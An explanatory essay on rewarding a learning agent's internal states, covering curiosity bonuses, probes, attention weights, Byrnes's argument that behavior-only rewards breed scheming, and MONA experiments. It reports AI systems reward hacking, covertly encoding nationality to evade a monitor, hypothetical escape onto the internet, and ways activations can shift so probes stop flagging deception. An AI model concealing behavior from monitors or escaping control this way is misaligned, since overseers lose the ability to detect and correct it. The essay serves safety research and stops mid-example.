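# Rewarding what a learning agent attends to rather than what it outputs

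## Rewards on behavior and rewards on internal states

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The learner, called an agent, acts on its surroundings, receives a number called a reward that grades the result, and changes so as to collect more reward over time. The reward usually depends on the agent's behavior and its results. It might be based on points in a video game, whether a program passes its tests, or a person's rating of an answer. In a smaller group of designs, the reward also depends on something inside the agent, such as how badly it predicted what happened next, which parts of its input it drew on, or the reasoning it wrote before answering.

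Two agents can behave the same way for different reasons, and a reward based only on behavior would score them the same. A reward based on internal states could distinguish them, but the agent might learn to evade the inspection of those states. For example, a penalty on deceptive thoughts might produce an agent that no longer deceives, or one that deceives in a way the inspection misses.

### Reward, policy, return and value

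Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, use the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1, and a dead battery, which means that somebody has to come to the rescue, costs 3. A policy is the robot's rule for acting: for each state, the probability of each action. The return is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

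$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return that the robot can expect from there if it keeps to its policy.

Some made-up numbers show how value differs from reward. Suppose a search brings in two cans on average, half of the searches that start on a high battery end on a low one, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A robot that searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low then has

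$$v(\text{high}) = 2 + 0.9\left[\tfrac12 v(\text{high}) + \tfrac12 v(\text{low})\right], \qquad v(\text{low}) = 0.9\, v(\text{high})$$

which works out at about 13.8 and 12.4. Recharging earns nothing at all, yet a low battery is worth 12.4, because of the searches that come after the recharge. If the robot instead keeps searching on a low battery, and half of those searches strand it, the values drop to 8.75 and 6.25.

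The robot does not know these values, so it estimates them from experience. Its current estimate is called a value prediction, and it improves this prediction using the reward prediction error, the difference between what it got and what it expected. Suppose it starts with a high battery, finds two cans and ends with a low battery. It gets a reward of 2 and reaches a state worth 0.9 × 12.4, for a total of about 13.2. It had predicted 13.8, so the error is about −0.6 and it lowers its estimate slightly. If the battery had stayed high, the error would have been about +0.6.

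Actions in this framework do not have to be physical. Sutton and Barto allow an action to be the choice of what to think about or where to focus attention, and a state to be something like having just been surprised. But they insist that the reward be computed outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is easy to arrange when the reward is for collecting cans, since the robot cannot fill its bin by deciding that the bin is full. It is harder when the reward depends on an internal state, because the agent's own learning produces the numbers that go into the reward formula, even if the agent cannot alter the formula.

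### Readouts, probes and attention weights

Here, an internal state is anything the learner computes before or apart from its final output. The robot's value prediction is one. In a language model, most internal states are activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or part of one) at every layer. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. A readout is any procedure that turns an internal state into a single number. A brain scanner with decoding software is a readout, and so is a person who reads a model's reasoning and scores it out of ten.

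A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and detects some concept in them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the simplest version. To build one for deception, a researcher collects honest and deceptive statements, runs the network on each, records the activations at one layer, and fits a set of weights $w$ that separates the two piles. The network itself does not change. For activations $h$, the probe's output is

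$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With $h = (1.0, 0.5)$, $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, the sum inside the brackets is 1.0 and the probe gives 0.73. Real activations run to thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

A good probe shows that a network's activations carry information about deception, but not that the network uses that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists the method's correlational nature among the main criticisms of it, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge care about what to conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. A correlate of deception may be enough for monitoring a network, but relying on one is riskier when training against the probe, because training can break the correlation and leave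 the deception unchanged.

Attention weights are a different sort of internal state, central to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. In a transformer they are the numbers that say how much each position in the text draws on each earlier position (and on itself). Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the three tokens "refund order please". Each position has a key, a vector that describes what it offers, and a value, a vector that holds the information it would pass on (no relation to the value of a state). The last position also has a query, a vector for what it is looking for. The network multiplies the query with each key, which in this example gives 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2, divides by the square root of the vectors' length (here $\sqrt2$), and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to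 one:

$$\text{softmax}(0.354,\ 0.707,\ 0.141) \approx (0.31,\ 0.44,\ 0.25)$$

So the attention weights for "please" are 31 percent on "refund", 44 percent on "order" and 25 percent on itself, and its new representation is the weighted average of their value vectors. A real model does this many times in parallel in each of its layers.

### Behaviorist rewards and the curiosity bonus

Steven Byrnes studies the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on externally visible actions and the state of the world. The name comes from the psychologists of the early and middle twentieth century who refused to discuss thoughts and studied only conduct. The can-collecting robot has a behaviorist reward, and so does a chatbot trained on human preferences. The model that scores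 the chatbot may be a large neural network, but it receives only the chatbot's text. Byrnes thinks nearly every reward in the literature is behaviorist, and he argues that such rewards eventually produce agents that misbehave when they can do so without being caught.

A behaviorist reward is a function $r(s, a, s')$ of the state, the action and the next state. A reward on internal states adds a term, giving $r(s, a, s') + \lambda\, g(h)$, where $h$ is an internal state and $g$ is a readout of it. The size of $\lambda$ sets how much the readout counts, and its sign sets whether the readout is rewarded or penalized.

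The alternative is rare, though it is not exotic. Byrnes's own example is the curiosity bonus, which dates back to 1991. The agent trains a second network to predict what it will see next, given what it sees now and what it is about to do. After each step it compares the prediction with what came, and the size of the miss is the reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write the bonus as

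$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ the action, and $\phi$ a network that condenses the picture into a shorter list of features. (In practice they used the squared distance between the predicted features and the actual ones.) Two agents can walk through the same door into the same room, and the one that has been there a hundred times gets almost nothing while the newcomer gets a lot. The behavior is identical; what differs is the state of each agent's predictor. One could object that the predictor is only a product of the agent's history, but then so is nearly everything inside a learner.

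Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments with a curiosity bonus as the only reward, and the better of their two main versions scored more points than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. In Breakout, the bonus favors knocking out bricks because this creates increasingly complicated patterns that are hard to predict, whereas losing all lives brings back the familiar opening wall. Curiosity also helped in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents that also received the bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

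The researchers then put a television in the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after a long enough run. The slowdown follows from the reward formula. Suppose the screen switches to one of eight pictures with equal probability. Even a perfect predictor gives each picture a probability of 1/8, so every channel change gives a reward of $-\log(1/8)$, about 2.1, no matter how often the agent repeats it. The reward for visiting a corridor shrinks with each visit, eventually to almost nothing. The agent therefore keeps watching the television, the only thing in the maze it can't learn to predict. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

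Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the bonus, also proposed a fix in the same year, which was to reward the drop in prediction error after a round of learning instead of the error itself. As *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) explains, the agent then earns no reward for noise, because its error on noise does not drop. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes another approach, in which the agent predicts the output of a fixed random network at its current state instead of predicting the future. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem, and offers a new method that, like Schmidhuber's, rewards learning progress.

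### Goodhart's law

The television is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The designers wanted the agent to seek out useful information, and prediction error tracked that well enough in places where surprise fades with familiarity. But an agent that maximizes prediction error will look for places where the error is high and the information isn't useful, and it needs to find only one. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) accordingly describes television-watching as reward hacking, which means collecting a reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

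Behaviorist rewards have the same weakness. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. They advise using the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, never how. A reward on internal states deliberately departs from that advice because the designer cares how the agent reaches its result. For example, the designer may want the model to reach an answer honestly, not merely to give one that looks honest.

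People disagree about whether this helps. One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that an agent can also game an internal reward, by faking the internal signature that the readout detects. Byrnes partly agreed, and said that his pessimistic argument applies in full to some rewards of this type, including curiosity, which he thinks makes an AI harder to align. Another reader suggested borrowing from statistics and having the reward function track its own uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from its estimate, so that strange cases earn little reward until somebody has looked into them. This requires a reward function that can detect when a case is unfamiliar. In the essay, Byrnes doubts a simpler penalty on unfamiliar cases because it would also discourage new ideas.

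### What each design reads

The brain may also reward internal states. In Byrnes's account, learned predictors called thought assessors use the current thought to forecast innate signals, and mostly innate circuits turn those forecasts into reward. A person can therefore get a reward just by thinking. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025), he gives the example of someone who realizes an hour late that a confusing remark was a compliment, and who feels good at that moment although nothing around them has changed.

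A training algorithm can use attention weights directly. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains models that handle both images and text using a policy gradient, a rule that makes whatever the model just tried more or less likely according to how it scored. It applies the rule to where the model attended rather than to the words it produced. This stretches the idea of a reward on internal states a little, because the score need not be based on the attention weights, even though training changes them directly. A designer could also score the weights themselves, for example by rewarding the model for looking where a human expert looked.

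A probe reads the model's activations, and its output feeds directly into the reward, so a high probability of deception lowers the reward. This is inexpensive because no human has to review anything while it runs, but it also means that people may not notice when the probe is wrong.

Chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. A person or a second language model reads and grades it. This is a borderline case because the model emits its reasoning token by token, just as it emits the answer, so the grade could be called behaviorist under a strict reading of Byrnes's definition. It belongs with the other cases because the grader treats the text as evidence of how the model reached its answer, and because the model can in principle reach that answer some other way.

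### Changed values or concealment

Suppose a designer penalizes a thought and the readout eventually stops registering it. This can happen in two ways. The learner may have come to value what the designer intended, so that the thought no longer arises or no longer influences it. Or the thought, or the conduct that went with it, may continue where the readout does not detect it. The second outcome is concealment, whether or not the learner planned it. A network whose activations drift out of line with the probe has concealed something in this sense, even if nothing in the network represents the probe.

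The readout is equally low in both cases, so telling them apart requires another observation. Attention weights provide a simple example. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that earlier researchers added a training penalty that drove a model's attention weights away from chosen words, and the model stayed as accurate as before. The weights are a poor guide to whether such a model still relies on those words, since *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that randomly shuffling attention weights often hardly changed a model's output. Deleting the word is a better test. In the earlier example, "refund order please", suppose that training has pushed the last position's weight on "refund" to zero. If deleting "refund" from the input leaves the answer the same, the model has stopped using the word. If the answer changes, the model still uses it, probably because the position for "order"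 picked up information about "refund" in an earlier layer and passed it along.

Deception is harder to test, because there is no word to delete. The nearest equivalent is to put the learner in a situation where the penalized conduct would benefit it and the readout plays no part, then check its behavior against facts the experimenter knows independently. Byrnes gives a human example. A man tries to escape from prison a few times, and each time the guards catch him and punish him harshly, until he stops trying. Then a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, with a bus outside about to leave for a country that will not send him back. If the punishments changed what he wants, he will stay in his cell and wait for the police. Byrnes takes it as obvious that he will get on the bus.

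One way to test a language model trained with a probe might be to switch the probe off and set a task in which a lie would raise the model's score and the true answer is already known. Checking the model with a new probe that wasn't used in training is a weaker test, because whatever the old probe missed, the new one may miss too. Even the test with the probe off can mislead, since a model that treats the test as monitored may answer honestly whether or not it would lie when unmonitored.

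## The argument that rewards on behavior alone teach concealment

Byrnes's standard example of a failure is an AI in a laboratory that cooperates with everyone but would copy itself onto the internet if it were sure that nobody would notice. The copy would gather money and power by any means available and use them to help the original. Byrnes calls such an AI a schemer, even if the opportunity never comes and it behaves well for as long as it runs. He argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that behaviorist rewards eventually produce schemers. He had worked the argument out a few months earlier in *Self-dialogue* (2025), a much longer debate between an optimist and a pessimist, which he began without knowing who would win. The pessimist won, with an argument that comes down to this:

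1. An agent that breaks a rule unseen gets the same behaviorist reward as one that keeps it, plus whatever the violation gained.
2. Oversight is imperfect, and an agent learns rules partly by breaking them, so training will include violations that nobody catches.
3. Learning gradually attaches the agent's motivation to whatever predicts reward best, and "follow the rules unless I can get away with it" predicts it better than "follow the rules".
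4. A capable agent applies that motivation to opportunities it has never met. Escape is one of them, because money and computing power help with almost any goal.

### The agent Byrnes has in mind

Byrnes is mostly thinking of what he calls brain-like AGI, which nobody has built yet. It would invent technologies and run complex projects using methods similar to the brain's. Such an agent learns a model of the world and a value function. It uses the model to imagine where a plan would lead, and the value function to score the imagined plan. The reward trains the value function but plays no direct part in planning. The agent also keeps learning while it works, as people do.

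These assumptions explain why Byrnes expects little from honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that the trainers secretly watch. Since the agent keeps its beliefs separate from its desires, getting caught mainly corrects its belief about which opportunities are safe. Byrnes's would-be escaper keeps wanting to leave prison however often the guards catch him. Byrnes also compares the agent to someone who likes good scones and, after buying a bad one, looks more closely at the next instead of deciding that good scones don't exist. He still recommends honeypots as a check on the agent, but not as the way to give it good motives.

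### Better oversight

How good would oversight have to be? Suppose a violation gains the agent $G$ if nobody notices and costs it $P$ if somebody does, and the chance of detection is $q$. Breaking the rule then pays on average when

$$q < \frac{G}{G+P}$$

With $G = 1$ and $P = 9$, the threshold is 10 percent. If the trainers catch 95 percent of violations, an agent that breaks rules indiscriminately loses about 8.5 per violation and soon stops. But an agent that can recognize the other 5 percent in advance gains 1 every time. So a high average catch rate isn't enough if the agent can predict the gaps. On the other hand, random inspections that catch every kind of violation at least 10 percent of the time would make all of them unprofitable, although most would go unpunished. (The threshold rises with the stakes. A violation worth 81 pays unless the chance of detection is at least 90 percent.)

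Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made a similar point in the comments on Byrnes's essay. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, had suggested in 2022 that the reward function should get smarter along with the agent, and Byrnes had objected that AI assistants helping with oversight would be imperfect. Shah replied that they only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. He also complained that Byrnes gave the adversarial AI perfect abilities while assuming the helpful ones were flawed. Byrnes rewrote the passage and now grants that assistants might keep a comparably powerful agent from sliding very far toward scheming.

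He kept the conclusion, because his claim is about what the agent would want if it were certain it would not be caught. A child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure may sincerely want to go to outer space. It is easy to stop him from going, but preventing the wish would mean keeping him off every hill and tree. Similarly, an agent that gets away with small violations learns that uncaught violations turn out well, even if inspections make the average violation not worth committing.

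The optimist in the dialogue objects that good motives and rewarded actions mostly go together, so the good motives should come to feel rewarding too, just as people keep checking their phones for likes even though there are often none. The pessimist replies that thoughts are easy to vary. An agent rewarded for saying what it believes will sooner or later say something it only 95 percent believes, get the same reward, and then try 90 percent. Because the reward depends only on what the agent says, how strongly it believes what it says can keep falling. This seems right for an agent that explores its own thinking that thoroughly, but how much real training does this is an empirical question.

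### Relying on how training generalizes

Training might still happen to produce an agent that dislikes breaking rules. One reason to hope so is that "follow the rules" is simpler than the same rule with an exception. Byrnes replies that game-playing programs already learn exceptions that predict reward, such as that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad unless the ghost has turned blue.

Christiano gives another reason an agent might stay honest. In an example that *Self-dialogue* quotes, a cleaner breaks a valuable vase. The cleaner can confess, say nothing, make a weak effort to hide the evidence, or buy an identical vase and construct an elaborate lie. The owner prefers confession to silence and silence to a weak cover-up, but rates the elaborate lie highest because it fools them. An agent that learns by small changes would have to pass through the badly rated options in between to get from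 confession to the elaborate lie, so it might stay honest. Byrnes denies that these intermediate steps always get bad ratings. Flattery often works, as does failing to mention something barely worth mentioning, and an agent can build up from there. They seem to disagree about how finely the overseer can discriminate, which may vary by task.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose have argued that training would dismantle any circuitry a network used for secret plotting, because the network could use that circuitry for something more useful. Byrnes points out that language models remember the name of a street in Warroad, Minnesota, through billions of training examples where the name is useless. He concedes that plotting on every query would waste computation, but says the network only needs to recognize the rare situations where misbehavior is possible.

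With all of these hopes, trainers still can't tell from good behavior in training whether an agent dislikes breaking rules or dislikes getting caught, because both kinds of agent behave alike whenever someone is watching.

### Does the argument apply to language models?

Byrnes is less confident about language models. They first learn by imitating human text, and in 2025 he thought that nearly all of their abilities came from that stage. In his view, reinforcement learning from human ratings adds little ability, and trainers limit how far it can change the model. If this training exploits a flaw in the reward, he thinks the model is more likely to write "bean bean bean" than to plan a coup. He worries more about reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, since models trained that way have often lied and cheated, and he expects more of this training to dilute the good behavior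 that came from imitation.

Byrnes restated the case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2026). Reinforcement learning and planning, he argues, turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", while imitating people does not, because most people are not ruthless. One commenter answered that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language model training, and that a model built on imitation might keep human-like goals as it improves. Byrnes asked him to imagine millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years. To develop new sciences, they would need a way to decide which ideas to keep. He thinks only selection by results would work, and that it would eventually outweigh whatever the models had learned from people. The commenter wondered whether models could also imitate how people invent things, guided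 by results but restrained by social instincts. Neither offered an experiment. On Byrnes's account, language models become less of an exception to his argument as reinforcement learning supplies more of their ability.

Some direct evidence supports a smaller claim, that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a language model to hide what it is doing. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to assess invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it, and then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The model soon stopped triggering the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing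 the nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh applicant's finances as healthy, but said an otherwise identical English applicant had "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's score dropped sharply.

In one run, however, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone. The team suspects that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. So the penalty did not teach the model to hide. The experiment does support premise 3, because the reward for correct decisions reinforced a violation that the monitor couldn't detect.

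### Approving single steps

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is a training method meant to remove the payoff for such schemes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. MONA drops that second part and replaces it with a judgment by an overseer:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without observing what happens. In the loan task, the summary now earns only the monitor's score. Covertly including the nationality earns nothing extra because the reward for it comes a step later, and the models trained this way did not do it. In a programming task where the model wrote its own tests before the code, ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests. MONA produced lower scores than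 ordinary training on the model's own tests, but higher scores on tests the model had never seen.

The approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model finish the loan task and used the outcome as the approval, the coded summaries reappeared. The method also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as code that checks for the expected test cases and prints the stored answers. An agent can still gain by fooling the overseer about the current step, so premise 1 still holds there.

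The source of the approval also matters. In another of the team's tests, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, but by blocking a camera it can push in two and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the team's released data that ordinary training led to this trick 91.5 percent of the time. With MONA and ideal approval, the agent never used the trick and did the intended thing 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned model. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended thing only 11.9 percent of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent had barely learned anything, and the lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

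Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make AI less capable. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, an earlier essay, he expects "a very big alignment tax" once AI is powerful enough for the problem to matter. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may reduce capability. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that baffled experts and that an overseer would have been unlikely to approve. They don't recommend MONA for current systems.

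Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, doubts that even ordinary training is as dangerous as Byrnes thinks. Training credits a reward only to actions taken within a limited period before it, so it can't reinforce schemes that take longer to succeed, and that period is short today. Another commenter expects it to grow to a year or ten years as companies train AI on longer tasks. Byrnes thinks the limit wouldn't apply to a brain-like agent, and gives the example of his ten-year-old, whose 30-year career plan covers more time than the child has been alive.

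### The same argument against internal rewards

The four premises apply with little change to rewards on thoughts. Suppose a reward also penalizes deceptive thoughts that a readout detects. The readout will miss some, and the agent will do better by having those. The reader of Byrnes's essay who raised the problem of faked internal signatures made the same point, that "follow rules unless you can get away with it" describes this reward too. In the inequality above, the readout raises $q$, but not to 1.

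Byrnes grants the point for curiosity and says the essay's main weakness is that it doesn't explain how the argument breaks down for other internal rewards. The reader still thought internal rewards would be an improvement. A plausible reason is that under a behaviorist reward, an agent can plan a deception without penalty until it acts, whereas a readout could also penalize any planning it recognizes.

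In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes tries to supply the missing explanation by drawing on human social instincts. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a button. Pressing it would vaporize a distant planet of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, and nobody would ever know. He wouldn't press it, although the four premises imply that he should have learned to like harming others unseen. He says the difference is that when he thinks about the aliens suffering, compassion produces a displeasure as real as stubbing a toe, whereas the AI in the laboratory is penalized only if someone catches it.

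But why don't people learn that distant suffering is harmless to them? Byrnes's answer is that part of the learning pauses. The brain learns to recognize the presence of other people from innate cues such as faces and voices. When those cues are absent, the learned detector stops updating but keeps responding to thoughts about people, so their absence never teaches it to stop. In terms of the premises, learning halts before the agent's motivation can fit the exceptions. Pride helps in another way, because it rewards people for what they are doing now and so doesn't directly call for a plan. (The same wish for approval can also make someone want to impress a friend tomorrow, which does invite planning and deception.)

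This suggests that some internal rewards escape the argument, but it isn't yet a design. Byrnes says that pausing the learning has its own problems, including that the outcome depends on the order of the agent's experiences and that someone has to decide how a frozen concept applies to new situations. The neuroscience is also tentative, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) he calls for much more experimental data to support what he describes as armchair hypotheses. People also cheat strangers they will never meet, so the human example shows at most that concealment isn't inevitable.

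A later reply to *Reward Function Design* proposes keeping the existing reward and making the agent risk-averse by passing the reward $w$ through the curve $u(w) = 1 - e^{\alpha w}$. With a negative $\alpha$, each extra unit of reward counts for less than the one before, which would make a gamble on not getting caught less attractive. But the curve would not change the ranking of two certain outcomes. In the case Byrnes is worried about, where the agent is sure of getting away with a profitable violation, it would still prefer the violation.

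## How a score on an internal state changes the learner

How a readout's score affects an agent's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) partly determines whether the agent learns internal states that the readout misses. Designers can add the score to the training loss (the quantity that training reduces) and differentiate through the readout, or they can add it to the reward. They can also compute it on a different network from the one they are training, or use it only to label or filter the training data. The same readout, with the same accuracy, puts very different pressure on the agent in each case.

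### Two terms in the gradient

Take a language model with parameters $\theta$ that writes a response $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$. Its activations on that response are $h_\theta(y)$, and a probe turns them into a deception score $g(h_\theta(y))$. If $r(y)$ is the reward for the task itself, the designer wants to raise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y) - \lambda\, g(h_\theta(y)) \,\big]$$

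The parameters enter this formula twice. They determine which responses the model writes, and also what its activations are on any given response. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give the general rule for such cases, which here produces one term for each:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(y) - \lambda\, g(h_\theta(y))\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\Big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta\, g(h_\theta(y))\Big]$$

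The first term makes each sampled response more or less likely according to its score. The second term holds the response fixed and changes the activations that go with it.

Adding the score to the loss uses the second term. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a small Google model, Gemma-3-1B, to predict toxic online comments while a probe penalized activations that looked toxic. The gradient of their loss is

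$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, \nabla_\theta\, g(h_\theta(y))$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word. The comments came from a dataset, so the model had no responses to choose between and the first term of $\nabla_\theta J$ played no part.

Adding the score to the reward uses only the first term. The policy gradient treats $r - \lambda g$ as a plain number and omits $\nabla_\theta g$. The method needs only the value of the score, so the readout can be a human judge or anything else that can't be differentiated. Schulman and colleagues note that such estimates tend to be noisier, and that the noise often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables, which in a language model include every token.

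A model with two parameters illustrates what the missing term does. One parameter sets how often the model lies. The other only shifts the activation that the probe reads. This second parameter doesn't affect $\pi_\theta(y)$, so a probe in the reward never changes it. If the text is fixed, a probe in the loss changes only the second parameter, shifting the activation until the score is low while the rate of lying stays the same.

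### Changing activations without changing behavior

Real networks don't have a parameter set aside for this, but many combinations of their parameters work the same way. The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, relies on being able to rotate this vector without changing the network's outputs.

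*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) has a short proof. Let $Q$ be a rotation matrix. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by $Q$, so that the stream contains $Qh$ where it used to contain $h$. Then replace every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WQ^\top$, which undoes the rotation. Before each read, the network rescales the vector according to its length, an operation written $N$. Rotation preserves length, so $N(Qh) = QN(h)$, and each reader computes

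$$WQ^\top Q\, N(h) = W N(h)$$

exactly as before.

For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and no rescaling, with $h = (3, 4)$. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ gives this vector a score of 3 and flags it as deceptive because the score is positive. A later layer with weights $(2, 1)$ computes 10 from the same vector. A quarter turn changes the vector to $(-4, 3)$ and the layer's weights to $(-1, 2)$, so the layer still computes 10. The probe's weights stay the same, so its score falls to −4 and it no longer flags the vector.

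The proof depends on how the network normalizes its vectors. It fails for networks that rescale a layer's output, with learned weights for each coordinate, before adding it to the stream. For networks that also subtract the mean of the coordinates, it covers only rotations that keep the direction with all coordinates equal on the same line. *SliceGPT* avoids this restriction by converting such networks first.

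Changes simpler than an exact rotation of the activations can also satisfy a probe without changing the model's behavior. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained a model by differentiating through a frozen harmfulness probe. The activations of harmful and harmless responses all shifted in the same direction until the harmful ones had crossed the probe's boundary. The probe's loss fell to zero, but the model kept complying with harmful requests. A KL penalty gives little protection against this because it compares only output probabilities. A pure rotation leaves those unchanged, so its KL penalty is zero.

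When the probe's score is part of the reward, the policy gradient does not push the learner to rotate its internal state in ways that leave its outputs unchanged. Along a path that leaves every output probability unchanged, $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ is constant for every response $y$, so the policy gradient has no component along that path, for each individual sample as well as on average.

Activations still drift for other reasons. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that when a model was trained by reinforcement learning on a coding reward, the performance of a probe fitted before training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. So a probe can become outdated under ordinary training, and some of the information it used may also become harder to read.

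### Frozen and retrained probes

A frozen linear probe in the loss pushes activations in the same direction whatever the text is about. Suppose harmful text is at +1 along that direction and harmless text is at −1, with the boundary at 0. Subtracting 2 from every activation along that direction moves them to −1 and −3. The probe now flags nothing, although the two kinds of text are still 2 apart. If the designers refit the probe on the new activations, the boundary moves to −2 and the probe catches the harmful text again.

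The main version of the method in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refits the probe after every update to the model. It runs a fixed set of labeled texts through the current model, fits the probe to the resulting activations, and then uses the probe to score the model's own fresh responses. Shifting all the activations together no longer improves the score, because the labeled examples shift too. The model has to write responses whose activations resemble those of the harmless examples, and an obvious way to do that is to write something harmless. The probe's direction turned by as much as 90 degrees over training, and this time the model's behavior did change. Fitting a new probe from scratch each time worked about as well as continuing from the old one.

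Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, is nevertheless more worried about regularly retraining a probe than about keeping it frozen. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he argues that a new probe can probably still read a model that has evaded a frozen one. Retraining blocks that easy evasion, so the model can continue the behavior only by representing the concept in a way that no probe of that kind can find. He still expects retraining to make the method more effective.

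A commenter objected that a model that has so far only moved its representations around will probably keep doing so. Nanda replied that refreshing the probe enough times would eventually make probing impossible. The Zurich and Tübingen results support the commenter's view, since new probes fitted after training worked nearly as well as probes on the original model. But those runs lasted at most 50 updates, and Nanda's prediction is about longer runs.

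### Is a probe in the reward safer, or only slower?

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay in favor of training on internal states, argues that using a probe in the reward is safer than differentiating through it. If a model produces 32 responses and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as reward hacking, very few of the other 16 will be hacks the probe missed, so the update mostly reinforces clean responses. Reinforcement learning selects among things the model already does, whereas differentiating through the probe lets training "wiggle the activations a bit", which is much easier than dismantling a complicated behavior.

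The form of the policy gradient supports part of this. With fixed parameters, the same prompt and response always produce the same activations. There are therefore never two versions of the same lie to compare, so the policy gradient can't reward the one with less detectable activations.

Critics reply that reinforcement learning is designed to optimize objectives that have no useful gradient. On this view, leaving out a derivative slows the search for an exploit but does not stop it, and any response that earns more reward while escaping detection will become more common. The model's text also affects its later activations, so a model could write a few sentences of self-justification and then lie in a state that the probe doesn't detect. Slower learning also means that the flagged lies take longer to disappear, which leaves more time to find variants by chance.

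One commenter on Nanda's essay guessed that using a probe in the reward is worse than differentiating through it. He suggested that differentiating through a probe mostly breaks that probe, but a model that learns to evade one by trial and error might evade others too. Nanda says he doesn't know how much harder a probe is to break without gradients, and thinks people should run the experiments.

Moving the probe into the reward removes the pressure to disguise a given lie, but training still pushes the learner toward lies that the probe already misses. How much this remaining pressure matters is a quantitative question.

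### A worked example

Suppose a model can answer a question honestly, with a lie that the probe flags, or with a lie that the probe misses. An honest answer earns 1. A lie earns 2 because the user likes it better, but the model loses 3 if the probe flags it, for a total of −1. Before training, 60 percent of the model's answers are honest, 39 percent are lies that the probe flags, and 1 percent are lies that it misses. The probe therefore catches 39 out of 40 lies.

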